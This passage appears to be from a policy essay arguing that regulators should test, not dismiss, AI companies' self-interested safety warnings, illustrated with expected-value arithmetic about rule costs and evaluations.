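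Critics on the left dismiss the companies' warnings because of the motive behind them. Three days after Amodei called for a slowdown in September, *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggested that the real reason could be Anthropic's and OpenAI's heavy spending rather than safety. That is possible, since slowing down does save money. But if that were the whole explanation, officials should have gone back to what they believed before Amodei wrote and looked for better evidence. METR published better evidence seven weeks later, and it mostly supported what he had said about the speed of research.

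Regulators can make an expensive mistake by dismissing a warning only because the company benefits from it. Suppose a company warns of a danger that would do $10 billion of damage, and a rule costing $1 billion would prevent it. Officials decide that the company would have issued the warning whether or not it was true, so they keep their earlier estimate of a 30% chance that the danger is real. The expected damage is still $3 billion, so the rule is worth its cost. Rejecting it would make sense only if their estimate were below 10%.

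If the rule costs $5 billion instead, officials who have moved to 39% should not adopt it on the company's word, but they should test the claim before deciding. The test described earlier, with its ratio of 8, would come back positive about 37% of the time, and a positive result would raise their estimate to 84%, which is high enough to justify the rule. Having that test before deciding is worth about $1.3 billion on average. Few model evaluations cost nearly that much, so dismissing the warning without testing it is an expensive mistake even if the warning turns out to be false.

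Officials have little time to check warnings. A company that sends them ten a month uses up the attention it will need for a real one. Officials could reasonably require companies to name the model, the danger and the evidence in each warning, and ignore warnings that don't include all three.

The officials in Curi's article wanted executives to talk less, but they were also angry that Amodei had met with the president in September without mentioning his models' activities on government websites. These complaints are consistent if the officials want fewer predictions and faster incident reports. But an executive who simply followed the advice to say less would probably cut incident reports first, because they embarrass the company most.
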